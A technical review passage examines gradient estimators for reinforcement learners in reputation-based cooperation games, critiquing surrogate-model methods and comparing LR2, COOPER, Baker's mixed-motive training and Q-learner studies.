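The method requires more information than REINFORCE. The learner must know the payoffs $b$ and $c$ to compute its simulated return, and must see the judgements that go into the records. It must also know whose record is whose, and in these experiments it reads each full history. Lin and colleagues have not tested shorter histories or records without identities. They designed the surrogates for partners who follow simple assessment rules like those in the table at the beginning, and tested populations of up to 30.

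Public reputation is the assumption most likely to fail outside a simulation. Every judgement in the game goes into one record that all future partners see. In many real settings, people form private opinions, see only some of what others do, and disagree about who is in good standing. A learner there could not observe most of the judgements it needs to fit its surrogates. The chain would also change, because a single act would alter many separate opinions of the learner instead of one shared score.

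## Where the analytic gradient is biased, noisy or zero

The reciprocity gradient is a product of slopes: how much a judgement changes with a gift, how much a score changes with a judgement, and how much the next gift changes with a score. If any slope is zero, the gradient is zero, and if several are large, the gradient can be very large. Robotics researchers encountered both problems when they began to differentiate through simulated physics, and most of their findings also apply to reputation.

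### When each estimator is unbiased

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares score-function and analytic gradients for policies that add Gaussian noise to their actions. The score-function estimator is unbiased if the policy is differentiable, even when rewards and the environment's responses jump. For the analytic gradient to be unbiased, the reward must also be smooth and the environment's responses must be free of jumps.

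Their simplest counterexample is a step function, which is easy to restate as a judge with a threshold. Suppose the judge approves any gift of at least one half, a good label is worth 3.2 to the donor, and giving costs 1 per unit. The donor gives $\theta$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At $\theta = 0.5$, the true slope of its expected return is

$$-1 + 3.2 \times 3.99 \approx 11.8,$$

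where 3.99 is the density of gifts at the threshold. A slightly higher $\theta$ lifts many gifts over the line. But a tiny change to any one gift almost never changes its label, so the analytic gradient is −1 for every sample. It has the wrong sign, and because it has no scatter, nothing in the samples reveals the error.

Replacing the step with a steep ramp removes the bias, but small batches can still give a misleading estimate. If approval rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01, the slope on the ramp is 100 and about 4% of gifts land there. The estimate is now correct on average, but about two-thirds of ten-gift batches contain no gift on the ramp, and their estimate is again exactly −1. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. In their robot tasks, it led the analytic gradient to different solutions, not just slower progress, and always refusing could be one such solution.

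The score-function estimator has the opposite weakness. For $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $n$ action dimensions and noise $\sigma$, Suh and colleagues bound its variance by

$$\frac{B_V^2\,B_\pi^2}{N}\cdot\frac{Hn}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $B_V$ limits the size of the return and $B_\pi$ limits how fast the policy's output changes with its parameters. The bound doesn't depend on the slopes of the environment. It is linear in the horizon $H$ only while $B_V$ stays fixed. If every step can add a reward, $B_V$ grows with $H$ and the bound grows as $H^3$. The bound also goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero, so the estimator is poorly suited to nearly deterministic policies.

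### Long chains of steep responses

The variance of the analytic gradient depends on the slopes themselves. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, start from the chain rule for a state that changes step by step:

$$\frac{ds_t}{ds_0} = \frac{ds_t}{ds_{t-1}}\cdots\frac{ds_2}{ds_1}\,\frac{ds_1}{ds_0}.$$

Twenty factors of 0.8 multiply to about 0.01, and twenty factors of 1.25 to about 87. When the state has several components, the factors are matrices, and their eigenvalues play the same role. Metz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot and found that the gradient's variance grew exponentially with the number of steps. The objective looked smooth when averaged over the policy's random choices, so the noise came from the gradient estimate rather than the problem itself.

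Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues had earlier found, in *PIPPS* (2018), how abruptly this can set in. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pendulum and balance it, they shifted the policy's parameters in one fixed direction and measured the gradient along the way, using 1,000 simulated trajectories. The analytic gradient was accurate at one end of the line, but its variance was about 400,000 times larger at the other, so matching the earlier accuracy there would have taken some 400 million trajectories. The score-function estimates stayed usable throughout.

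These limits still apply, and two recent papers treat them as known. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) says the choice between the estimators depends on how smooth the reward is and how large the environment's slopes are. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on safe robot control, adds that gradients can vanish or explode over long trajectories. One common remedy is to differentiate through a short stretch of the episode and let a critic estimate the rest. In a reputation game, the short stretch would often end before the benefit arrives. The critic would then have to value the learner's own reputation, and the worked example showed that it can do this only if that reputation is among its inputs.

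### Mixing the two estimators

A weighted average can use the analytic gradient where it is precise and the score function elsewhere. If the two estimates are independent and unbiased, with variances $V_1$ (analytic) and $V_0$ (score function), the average has the least variance when the analytic one gets the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{V_0}{V_0 + V_1}.$$

Parmas and colleagues apply this at every step of the backward pass, so they can compute the gradient analytically over short stretches without multiplying slopes along the whole trajectory. On one version of the pendulum task with moderate noise, the analytic gradient succeeded in 74% of experiments, a score-function variant in 96% and the mixture in 99%. With a hundredth of the noise variance, the score-function variant dropped to 57%, below the analytic gradient's 69%, and the mixture reached 82%.

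The weights fail where empirical bias occurs, because a batch that misses the ramp has a measured variance of zero and the wrong estimate gets all the weight. Suh and colleagues therefore limit how far the mixture may depart from the score-function estimate. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) reran those experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* and confirmed the problem, but found that the limit needed retuning for every task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. They replaced it with a test of whether the gradients vary as much as expected from the returns. On two standard walking and hopping tasks, they then made the ground contact 10 to 50 times stiffer and got the best results without any such test, using variance weights computed separately for each step. They conclude that variance is the main obstacle in these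 tasks and bias is a minor one.

The diagnosis for reputation depends on the judge. If the judge assigns good and bad labels at a sharp threshold, the analytic gradient can miss the jump, which is the problem that worried Suh and colleagues. Lin and colleagues use a smooth version of Stern Judging that rises over a wide range of gifts, so missed jumps are unlikely to matter much. A learner with surrogates could calculate both estimates in simulation without extra real episodes, but Lin and colleagues use only the analytic one.

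### Flat regions under Stern Judging

Some zero gradients are not estimation errors. Differentiating the smooth Stern Judging formula with respect to the gift $a$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial a} = \tfrac{5}{2}\,\operatorname{sech}^2\!\big(5(a-\tfrac12)\big)\,\tanh\!\big(5(s-\tfrac12)\big).$$

When the recipient's standing $s$ is exactly one half, the reward for helping a good recipient and the penalty for helping a bad one cancel. The last factor is then zero, so the slope is zero and the judgement is one half for every possible gift.

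If everyone starts with a score of one half and uses Stern Judging, every judgement is one half, so the scores never change, whatever the agents do. Giving then only lowers the giver's payoff, so an exact gradient correctly leads to refusing, and a better estimator would not help. The problem is specific to Stern Judging, since the corresponding formula for Simple Standing has a slope of 1.25 for a medium gift to the same recipient.

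Lin and colleagues avoid what they call a gradient "dead-zone" by starting from the reputations that a Stern Judging population settles into, about 96% of which are good. But with those starting reputations, always helping performs nearly as well as the best conditional policy, as the worked example showed. Their learner acquired a conditional policy against Stern Judging partners when initial reputations were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1.

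When an even spread puts only half of the recipients in good standing at the start, a new policy that gives everyone nearly the same amount moves towards refusing to give, as in the worked example. Its average gift shrinks while the difference between its gifts to good and bad recipients grows, and the result may depend on which change is faster.

A shrinking gift matters because the formula is also nearly flat when the gift is close to zero. For a recipient with a perfect score, the slope is 2.47 at a medium gift but only 0.066 at no gift. With $b = 10$ and $c = 1$, as in these experiments, giving slightly more than nothing benefits the donor only if later partners increase their gifts by more than 1.5 for each unit of reputation. Refusing can therefore be a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, even where full gifts would bring a good return.

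Noise can help here because, as Suh and colleagues point out, it lets some samples escape a flat region and reveal which way leads out. By the formula above, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the simulated gifts would raise the average slope at zero from 0.066 to about 0.4. Partners would then need to respond by only about 0.25 per unit. Lin and colleagues add noise when the learner collects data, but not when it calculates the gradient.

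### What the surrogates have seen

Surrogates fitted only to a learner's current behavior are unreliable for any other behavior. Lin and colleagues encountered this problem with two Stern Judging partners. As the learner settled into helping agents in good standing, its recent records came to consist mostly of large gifts to them.

| Models of the partners | Runs with a conditional policy | Mean payoff |
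|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5 of 5 | 3.25 |
| Fitted during training | 1 of 3 | 2.56 |
| Fitted during training, with some noise in the gifts | 0 of 3 | 2.71 |
| Fitted to random gifts, then frozen | 7 of 10 | 2.81 |

Full cooperation would give a payoff of 4.5. In the last row, the seven runs with conditional policies averaged 3.06, 94% of the payoff with exact models. The other three settled on constant policies and received about 2.22.

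The explanation is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. The successful version also used more noise, trained for longer and had a lower learning rate, so random exploration and freezing may not explain all of the improvement. The samples are also small. If the second and fourth methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable to the fourth about 31% of the time. That falls to about 6% if we pool the two unsuccessful versions, which together had one success in six.

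A different experiment points the same way. Here the learner trained only its judging policy, against one partner that gives more when its own reputation is high and another that never gives. Both judge by Simple Standing, so a starting reputation of one half causes no dead zone. With exact models, all ten runs from that starting point learned to judge the two partners differently. With surrogates, runs from the same starting point ended with a constant judging policy, whereas runs from evenly spread reputations produced policies that varied with the gift. Poor coverage would explain this and a flat objective would not. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the cost of giving was 1 with exact models and 5 with surrogates.)

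### Do errors shrink along the chain?

On an evenly spaced grid of inputs, the frozen surrogates' largest error was only 0.012 and their average error was near zero. Still, the payoff the learner predicted in simulation exceeded its real payoff by about 1.0 per encounter. When the learner refitted its surrogates during training, the gap was between 0.1 and 0.3.

Lin and colleagues argue that such errors stay bounded because each step from one reputation to the next multiplies them by 0.25. That number is the greatest slope of the logistic function, which networks often use to keep an output between 0 and 1. But a network also multiplies its inputs by weights before it applies that function, and the weights can be large. One of the paper's own hand-written partners, HybridCoop, gives

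$$\operatorname{logistic}\!\Big(10\big(\tfrac12 s_{\text{own}} + \tfrac12 s_{\text{recipient}} - \tfrac12\big)\Big).$$

Its gift rises by up to $10 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = 1.25$ per unit of the recipient's reputation, five times the supposed limit. Stern Judging's slope is about ten times the limit.

A slope of that size can amplify a small difference in score. Suppose a series of agents always give the full amount, and each agent's score is the latest judgement it received. The first recipient has a score of 0.51, barely above neutral. The agent who gives to it gets 0.525, and the scores of successive givers are 0.56, 0.645, 0.81 and 0.95. The difference from neutral grows from 0.01 to 0.45 in five steps.

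The growth then stops because the formula flattens again near 0 and 1. In this series, influence grows while reputations are uncertain and fades once they are settled. This limits the size of the effects, so reputations may well avoid the endless growth that Metz and colleagues found in physical simulations. Averaging the last $n$ judgements would spread the effect over $n$ turns but leave its total about the same.

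The payoff gap is itself hard to square with a factor of 0.25. If errors shrank that fast, an error of 0.012 in each output could build up to no more than

$$0.012\,\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots\right) = 0.016.$$

With a benefit of 10 and the learner receiving in half of its encounters, this would distort the payoff by less than 0.1, but the actual gap was more than ten times that. Lin and colleagues suggest the gap arises because small errors compound over about 50 encounters, which can't happen if each step removes three quarters of the error.

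The gap existed before the first policy update, so it did not start with the policy learning to exploit the model's mistakes, which is often why models overestimate payoffs. It might come from some difference between the simulated and the real episodes, such as the noise that the learner adds to its real gifts.

A constant gap would be harmless, because adding a constant to the payoff leaves its gradient unchanged. The learner needs correct slopes, which accurate outputs don't guarantee. An error of $0.01\sin(100a)$ never exceeds 0.01, yet it changes the slope by as much as 1. Comparing the surrogates' slopes with the real partners' would have been more informative than the grid errors or the predicted payoffs.

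### When each pair meets only once

In most of these experiments, the same agents met repeatedly within an episode. Lin and colleagues also tried a single round-robin, where each agent has exactly one chance to give to each other agent. The learner trained both its action policy and its judging policy, and its partners were HybridCoop and an agent that never gives.

| | Repeated meetings | One meeting per ordered pair |
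|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, judging policy | 0.0135 | 0.0026 |
| Gradient norm, action policy | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Runs with a constant judging policy | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Payoff, relative to full cooperation | 98% | 80% |

The action policy stayed conditional in six of the seven runs with single meetings. Lin and colleagues conclude that the gradient for the judging policy became too weak, even though that policy's learning rate was 100 times higher.

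The measured norms are weak evidence for this. They come from two runs per condition, and the reported spreads (0.024 and 0.009) are larger than the averages. The size of a gradient also matters less with Adam, the optimiser the learner used, because Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. If every gradient were five times smaller, Adam would take almost the same steps. A smaller gradient could still hurt learning if it were harder to distinguish from noise, but the norm alone doesn't measure that.

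The rules of the game suggest a simpler explanation, which the paper does not consider for this case. The learner judges HybridCoop only after receiving a gift from it. In a single round-robin, that is HybridCoop's only gift to the learner, so a good judgement comes too late to make HybridCoop more generous. The other partner never gives anything. Because the learner gives more to well-regarded agents, improving HybridCoop's reputation can only lead the learner to give it more later, which would lower the learner's own payoff.

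How the learner judges the agent that never gives can still matter. That agent's reputation affects how HybridCoop and the learner treat it, how it judges them in return, and therefore what HybridCoop later gives the learner. Both of the learner's partners use Simple Standing, which approves of nearly any act towards an agent in bad standing, so a low reputation for the agent that never gives protects the reputations of the other two. If this reasoning is right, the learner's best policy is the constant one of judging everyone harshly.

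On this account, the seven constant policies may be correct answers. The payoff would fall because the learner can no longer make HybridCoop more generous, and no learning method could recover that loss. Lin and colleagues accept a similar explanation for a related game, where they describe the best judging policy under single meetings as nearly flat. The joint case would be easy to check because three agents have six encounters, which can occur in only 720 orders. A program could run through them all with the exact partners and compare constant with conditional judging.

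The effect on action policies depended on the partners' norm. Against Stern Judging partners, a learner that trained only its action policy earned 73% of the full-cooperation payoff with either kind of matching. Against Simple Standing partners, its payoff fell from 91% to 70%.

### The bias from discrete acts

If an agent can only help or refuse, its act has no slope to differentiate. Lin and colleagues handle this case with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which for two options takes the form

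$$\tilde a = \operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\frac{\theta + L}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the log-odds of helping, $L$ is random noise from a logistic distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a very low temperature, $\tilde a$ is almost always close to 0 or 1, and it is close to 1 with the correct probability. At higher temperatures it often lies in between. The gradient is then exact for a game with partial acts but biased for the real game, because the simulated judges respond to half-gifts that nobody can make.

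The size of the bias can be worked out for a single gift to a recipient in perfect standing, with the smooth Stern Judging formula and the $\tau = 0.5$ that Lin and colleagues use. (These figures are a calculation for this example, not results from the paper.) When the policy helps half the time, the relaxation makes the cost term of the gradient 14% too small and the benefit term 4% too small. This slightly favours helping. As the probability of helping approaches zero, the errors change sign, and the cost term becomes too large by a factor of

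$$\frac{\pi\tau}{\sin(\pi\tau)} \approx 1.57,$$

while the benefit term becomes only about 10% too large. A learner that rarely helps would therefore continue towards refusing unless the benefit exceeded about 1.43 times the cost, although in the real game any benefit above the cost is enough. The worked example's benefit of 3.2 times the cost would be safe. A long or unreliable chain of reputations, where the expected benefit only just covers the cost, would not.

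Lowering the temperature reduces the bias and increases the variance. At $\tau = 0.05$ the cost factor falls to 1.004. But for a policy that helps half the time, the share of relaxed acts between 0.1 and 0.9 falls from 50% to about 5%, and nearly all of the gradient comes from those acts. Onoda and colleagues use a low-temperature logistic curve to show how a small batch can miss the rare large slopes, which makes its estimate look far more precise than it is.

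The bias did not prevent learning in the one discrete game that Lin and colleagues tested, a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 per round and mutual defection pays 1. They report that the learner adopted conditional policies against both sets of partners. It averaged 2.47 when one partner always defected and 3.62 against two Stern Judging partners. The second average is above 3 because the learner sometimes defected on a partner in good standing to collect the temptation payoff of 5. Lin and colleagues used only one temperature, so the effect of the bias on these results is unknown.

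When only two acts are possible, a learner with surrogates could also skip the relaxation and compare simulated returns after helping and after refusing, as suggested for the worked example. This requires an additional simulation for each of the learner's turns as donor, but no partial acts.

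## Sampled learners that do make use of reputation

According to Lin and colleagues, learners that rely on sampled rewards typically settle on constant policies when their returns depend on reputation. Several such learners have reached high cooperation in games with reputations, but that alone does not contradict the claim, because an agent that always helps also has a constant policy. To show that a policy is conditional, an experimenter has to vary a partner's reputation or conduct and check whether the agent treats that partner differently. It also matters how much of the credit assignment the designers did in advance, since some reward agents directly for being well regarded.

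### Paying agents for their reputation

In LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), an agent's reputation enters its own reward. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) places 400 agents on a square grid, where each agent plays a social dilemma with its four neighbours in every round. Each agent has two neural networks, an acting policy and an evaluating policy. The acting policy takes the reputations of the agent and its neighbours as input and outputs a single action, cooperate or defect, for all four games. The evaluating policy takes the neighbours' latest actions and reputations as input and outputs a mark for each neighbour. An agent's reputation $P$, between 0 and 1, is a running average of the marks it has received.

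PPO trains the acting policy, but it replaces the agent's payoff $r_{\text{env}}$ with a reshaped reward:

$$r = \big[\beta + (1-\beta)P\big]\,r_{\text{env}}.$$

At $\beta = 0.6$, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff and one with the worst reputation keeps 60% of it. At $\beta = 1$, reputation has no effect on the reward.

LR2's evaluating policy learns by comparing what the agent earns from one neighbour with what it earns from its neighbours on average. The published formula sums these differences over all the neighbours, which always gives zero, so the comparison presumably applies to one neighbour at a time. A penalty discourages marks that differ from the ones other agents give the same neighbour. A mark can change a neighbour's behaviour only after the neighbour has learned from it, so the published update differentiates through the neighbour's learning step, which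 means this half of LR2 is not purely sampled.

Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. An agent gets $T$ for defecting on a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. When $T = 1 - S$, this is the donation game with both agents as donors, scaled so that $b - c = 1$. At $T = 1.3$ and $S = -0.3$, where the benefit $b$ is about 4.3 times the cost $c$, LR2 agents cooperated 98% of the time. Agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions, without reputations, never cooperated.

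The evaluating policies clearly distinguished defectors from cooperators. By the end of training, defectors had an average reputation below 0.1, while cooperators averaged about 0.75 even at $T = 1.37$, the hardest setting in that experiment.

The reshaped reward can explain much of the cooperation without any response from the neighbours. Suppose that steady cooperators have a reputation of 1, steady defectors have a reputation of 0, and $k$ of an agent's four neighbours cooperate. Cooperating then brings the agent more reward than defecting when

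$$k + (4-k)\,S > \beta\,k\,T.$$

The table gives the smallest $k$ that satisfies this at $S = -0.33$, next to the cooperation that Ren and colleagues measured. (The calculation is not in their paper.)

| $\beta$ | $k$ needed at $T=1.30$ | Cooperation | $k$ needed at $T=1.37$ | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 98% | 3 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 82% | 3 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 15% | 4 | 0% |

Cooperators' average reputation, which was only about 0.75 at $T = 1.37$, can explain the drop to 15% in the middle row. At that reputation, the agent needs all four neighbours to cooperate, rather than the three it needs in both columns when cooperators have a reputation of 1.

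The calculation doesn't explain why cooperation disappeared when each agent played eight others per round, whether on a grid or with random partners. The condition depends only on the share of partners who cooperate, yet cooperation stayed at 98–99% with one or four random partners.

A comparison of fixed assessment rules also suggests that the reshaped reward produced most of the cooperation. Ren and colleagues replaced the learned marks with standard rules on the same grid. Image scoring produced 80% cooperation at $T = 1.30$ and 11% at $T = 1.37$, against 82% and 15% for learned marks, so learning to judge added very little to a rule that simply approves of cooperation. Stern Judging, which did best in the evolutionary and Q-learning studies, produced no cooperation. This makes sense if the agents in those tests also received the reshaped reward. Cooperating always improves an agent's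 reputation under image scoring, and therefore its share of the payoff, but under Stern Judging, cooperating with badly regarded neighbours lowers both.

Cooperation also depended on nearly every agent having the reshaped reward. When 10% of the agents were rewarded only for their own payoffs, cooperation at $T = 1.30$ fell from 82% to 35%, and when 30% were, it fell to zero. Because each agent made one choice for all its neighbours, it could not refuse to cooperate with a selfish neighbour without also refusing the other three.

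### Does LR2 assume what it should show?

Lin and colleagues object that LR2 hard-codes the assumption that reputation is valuable. As in the grid models that put reputation into the reward, an LR2 agent gains from a good reputation even if its neighbours ignore reputations when they act.

Ren and colleagues intend the reshaped reward to make agents consider their effect on neighbours, and they describe reputation as a "proxy for long-term rewards". Their main aim is to let a population develop its own way of judging, without a norm designed beforehand. The reward formula serves that aim, but it also partly determines what the labels "good" and "bad" mean. Ren and colleagues write that these labels have no inherent meaning at the start, yet multiplying the payoff by reputation makes a high reputation desirable whenever the payoff is positive.

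*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* makes a different criticism. When an agent cooperates and its partner defects, its payoff is negative, and a good reputation makes the reshaped reward worse. The paper calls this amplifying the loss, although the reshaped loss never exceeds the original one. The problem is rare on the grid, where at $S = -0.33$ a cooperator's total for the round is negative only if all four neighbours defect. With a single partner per round, it happens every time the partner defects.

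The formula may not describe the released software in every case. Lin and colleagues report that by default the code adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff, and that it multiplies only when the coefficient is below 1. However, the published tests of $\beta$ use values from 0.5 to 0.7, and the results for 0.6 are identical to the standard grid results elsewhere in the appendix, so at least those results should come from the multiplying version.

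Lin and colleagues used the additive default when they tested LR2 as a baseline, and it produced constant policies. This is surprising, because an additive bonus should make the problem easier. By their account, a new judgement immediately moves the reputation halfway towards itself. With smooth Stern Judging, a full gift to a recipient in perfect standing raises the judgement by about 0.98 compared with no gift, so the bonus rises at once by

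$$4 \times 0.5 \times 0.98 \approx 1.96.$$

A full gift takes 1 from the giver, and making it to a recipient in the worst standing would also lower the bonus by 1. If the reproduction worked this way, LR2 had an immediate incentive to discriminate and still didn't do so. In that case, a long chain through other agents cannot explain the failure, and the cause is perhaps the training or the inputs the networks received.

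### PPO with the reward left alone

Ren and colleagues also trained agents at $\beta = 1$. These agents saw reputations and learned to assign them, but reputation no longer directly affected the reward. A good reputation could increase an agent's reward only by changing what its neighbours did.

| Method | $b/c = 11$ | $b/c \approx 4.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Past actions only | 0% | 0% |
| Reputation seen, reward unchanged | 95% | 0% |
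| LR2 | 100% | 98% |

The 95% figure is more relevant to the claim about sampled gradients than any of LR2's own results. In that game an agent always gains immediately by defecting, so cooperation would be hard to sustain unless neighbours responded to it. The agents that saw only past actions could in principle have reciprocated but never learned to cooperate, so the marks evidently helped.

The chain in this experiment is short, though, because the same four neighbours receive an agent's help, judge it and decide how to treat the agent in the next round. This is close to direct reciprocity. Ren and colleagues also never vary the reputations shown to a trained acting policy to see whether its choice changes. Each agent has its own network, so a patch of cooperators on the grid could be agents that always cooperate. Sustained cooperation does not prove that agents respond to reputation either,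 because the learning rate declines during training and may have fallen too low for them to discover that defecting would earn more reward.

### Learning to judge from payoffs

*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* introduces COOPER (Cooperation with Emergent Reputation), in which agents learn both how to judge others and how to act, without adding reputation to the reward. Each agent keeps its own score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, with no public record, and shares its scores with its neighbours in a social network. Random pairs of agents then play each other.

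Three networks handle this information. A gossip module merges the agent's scores with those of its neighbours. The acting policy uses the merged score for the current partner and the neighbours' scores for the agent itself. After the game, an interaction module revises the partner's score based on what both agents did in their last two meetings.

In a population of ten, an agent plays about eight other games before it meets the same partner again, so a revised score would normally not affect its rewards until then. COOPER shortens this delay by changing the order of the modules in training. The agent acts on the old score, but during training the program feeds the revised score into the acting policy and computes how probable the action just taken would have been. If the action turned out better than expected, the update adjusts the acting policy and both judging modules together to make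 that action more probable.

This gives the interaction module an immediate gradient, but the usual argument for the score-function estimator no longer applies. That estimator is unbiased when it uses the probability with which the agent chose its action. COOPER's revised score already depends on the action, so the probability used in the estimator can differ from the one used to choose the action, and subtracting a baseline can change the average update. The paper presents the reordering as a way to keep judging and acting aligned and does not examine the bias.

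COOPER estimates the value of later rewards by mixing sampled returns with a critic's estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a mixing weight of 0.95, a reward nine rounds later still has a direct weight of about 0.58 in the estimate. The acting policy also takes the agent's own reputation as input, which the state in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiments probably left out.

In a first set of tests, a single COOPER agent joined nine agents that followed fixed rules. Agents in one group began by cooperating and then copied their partner's last action, but refused partners with poor reputations. COOPER learned to cooperate with them. An agent that always cooperates would act the same way, so this is a weak test of whether COOPER's policy is conditional.

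A second group defected unless the partner's reputation exceeded 0.5. Reputations started at 0, and each observed act of help raised them by 0.25. A partner relying only on its own experience would therefore need to receive help three times before helping in return. Each act of help reduced the helper's payoff by 0.3 and raised the recipient's by 0.5. If both agents decide at each meeting, as in the paper's example, COOPER would lose 0.9 in those three meetings and then gain 0.2 in each later one. An episode of 50 rounds has only five or six meetings with each partner, so COOPER could not make up that loss if its partners relied only on their own experience.

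Gossip matters because it lets a partner hear about help that COOPER gave to someone else. COOPER kept up a high rate of cooperation here and earned more than the baselines. By the calculation above, which is not in the paper, its extra reward must have come at least partly through third parties, so a learner using sampled rewards had found the indirect benefit. One baseline was a PPO learner whose observations contained the same raw information, so seeing its reputation was not enough for PPO to do as well. Again, always cooperating would have worked, so the test doesn't establish that COOPER's policy was conditional.

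Better evidence comes from a mixed population that included two agents that always cooperated, regardless of reputation. COOPER gave different types of partner different scores and cooperated slightly less with the unconditional cooperators. An agent that maximized only its next payoff would have exploited them fully, but doing so would have damaged its reputation with everyone else.

### A norm of taking turns with oneself

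When all ten agents used COOPER, they cooperated in about 73% of encounters on a network with a few highly connected hubs, even though the benefit was only 1.67 times the cost. PPO agents ended up defecting. That comparison is hard to interpret because the PPO agents had no modules for assigning reputations, and the paper does not specify what filled the reputation entries in their observations when every agent used PPO.

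Cooperation depended on the gossip and on the starting conditions. With the same number of training steps, cooperation fell to 40% with 30 agents and 34% with 60. It fell to 38% when all scores started at 1 instead of 0, and to 47% when agents could misreport their scores. Without the interaction module, cooperation never emerged.

COOPER also did better than its baselines in a coin game, where two agents move around a five-by-five grid. Picking up a coin earns 1, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The improvement was moderate, according to the paper.

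An unusual norm emerged in the donation game on a fully connected network. An agent cooperated when its score for its partner was neutral or good and defected when the score was low. The agent's own action then changed that score, with cooperation lowering it by about 1 and defection raising it by about 1. Two such agents cooperate in one meeting, defect in the next, and keep alternating.

The policy is conditional in that its output changes with the score it reads. But in the paper's two-player description, the score contains nothing about how the partner behaved, so an agent would alternate in the same way with a partner who always defected.

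The authors call the policy a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by switching to another policy on its own. They check only a single defection. The defector gets 0.5 and then −0.3, instead of 0.2 and then 0, so the totals are equal. But an agent that defects in every meeting does better:

| Policy against an alternating partner | Payoffs in successive meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|
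| Alternating | 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0, … | 0.10 |
| Always defecting | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, … | 0.25 |

Under the rule as published, always defecting therefore earns two and a half times as much. Gossip about the defector might prevent this in the full population, but the two-player example does not include gossip.

The training order may have encouraged this norm. The interaction module receives the agent's own latest act as input, and training uses its output to predict that same act, so it would not be surprising if the score mainly tracked the agent's own conduct. Testing COOPER's trained agents with a partner who always defects would show how much the partner's conduct matters.

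### Training with partners whose motives vary

An older OpenAI experiment tested this directly. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents with PPO. In some episodes the agents cared only about their own payoffs, and in others they shared rewards with teammates in random proportions. Each agent received only a noisy indication of who shared with whom, and some agents had better information than others.

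Baker expected this uncertainty to make agents reactive, because an agent that doesn't know whether its partner is a friend has to judge from the partner's actions. But when every learner is selfish and settles on defection, all partners behave alike, so an agent has nothing to react to.

The shared rewards also make some partners cooperative from the start. In Baker's two-player game, helping costs 2 and gives the partner 4. Suppose an agent puts weight $u_1$ on its own payoff and $u_2$ on its partner's, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Helping immediately raises its reward when

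$$4u_2 > 2u_1,$$

which happens three quarters of the time. Two agents form a team in half of the episodes, so helping pays at once for a given agent in about three eighths of them. Training therefore produces cooperative partners without anyone having to discover a delayed benefit first.

Baker tested the agents without the shared rewards or the uncertainty. Agents trained only with selfish rewards defected against each other. Those trained with mixed motives cooperated, and their policies depended on what the partner did: they defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocity never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and knew who their teammates were.

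Baker tested indirect reciprocity by training agents in groups of three. In each round, two randomly chosen agents played while the third watched. There was no assessment rule or public record, so an agent had to remember what it had seen. In one test, a trained agent only watched until the last round, then met a partner for the first time. It defected much more often if that partner had always defected against others than if the partner had always cooperated. This is direct evidence that a sampled method can produce a policy that responds to how a partner has treated others.

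A second test required more careful judgement. A trained agent played several rounds with another trained agent, watched that agent play a constant defector, and then met both. Baker defined perfect play as cooperating with the familiar agent and defecting against the constant defector. The watching agent therefore had to excuse any refusal by the familiar agent to help the defector, which image scoring does not distinguish from other refusals. In some runs, the watching agent cooperated up to 60% more with the familiar agent than with the defector, but its play was far from perfect.

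This result improved greatly when the agents trained against more past versions of their opponents' policies. In the two-player game, Baker found that both past versions and unequal information were crucial to reciprocity. Past policies expose a learner to a wider range of behaviour, much as random gifts gave the surrogates of Lin and colleagues better data about how partners respond.

The agents learned under altered rewards, so this does not show selfish learners discovering reciprocity by themselves. But in the two-player game, about half of the training episodes had no shared rewards, and agents could often tell which episodes these were. They could therefore have learned to defect whenever their rewards appeared selfish. Instead they cooperated when tested with purely selfish rewards, which suggests that they had learned through PPO how their partners would react. Habits from the shared-reward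 episodes may also have contributed.

### Q-learners with both reputations in view

In the experiments of Chiva Gil (2026), Q-learners made use of reputation without reward shaping or specially designed partners. A population of 500 learners played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with random partners. A central rule assigned reputations, and each agent saw its own and its partner's. Each agent's reward was its payoff alone.

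The population learned to cooperate selectively according to reputation under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, but collapsed into mutual defection under image scoring and Shunning. In the successful populations, discriminators and defectors competed at first, and once enough agents discriminated, the rest quickly followed. The tipping point took fewer discriminators under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing.

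The learning algorithm also affected how often a population reached this outcome. Chiva Gil compared several variants and found that random variation in the updates and learning rates that depended on how often each state-action pair occurred both helped. The finding about random variation agrees with the earlier analysis of noisy updates in the stag hunt.

These agents rarely met the same partner again, so direct reciprocity could not have sustained the cooperation. They also used one-step targets, which can credit a helpful act correctly when the state includes the agent's own reputation, as in the worked example.

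It is therefore wrong to claim that sampled gradients can never recover the value of reputation, and Lin and colleagues qualify their own claim with "typically" and "often". Their game is harder because gifts vary in amount and a reputation can depend on many judgements. But their learner's partners already respond to reputation, whereas all 500 Q-learners had to learn to do so together. Rerunning the actor-critic learners that Lin and colleagues tested, with the learner's own reputation added to the critic's inputs, would show how much of their failure comes from sampling.

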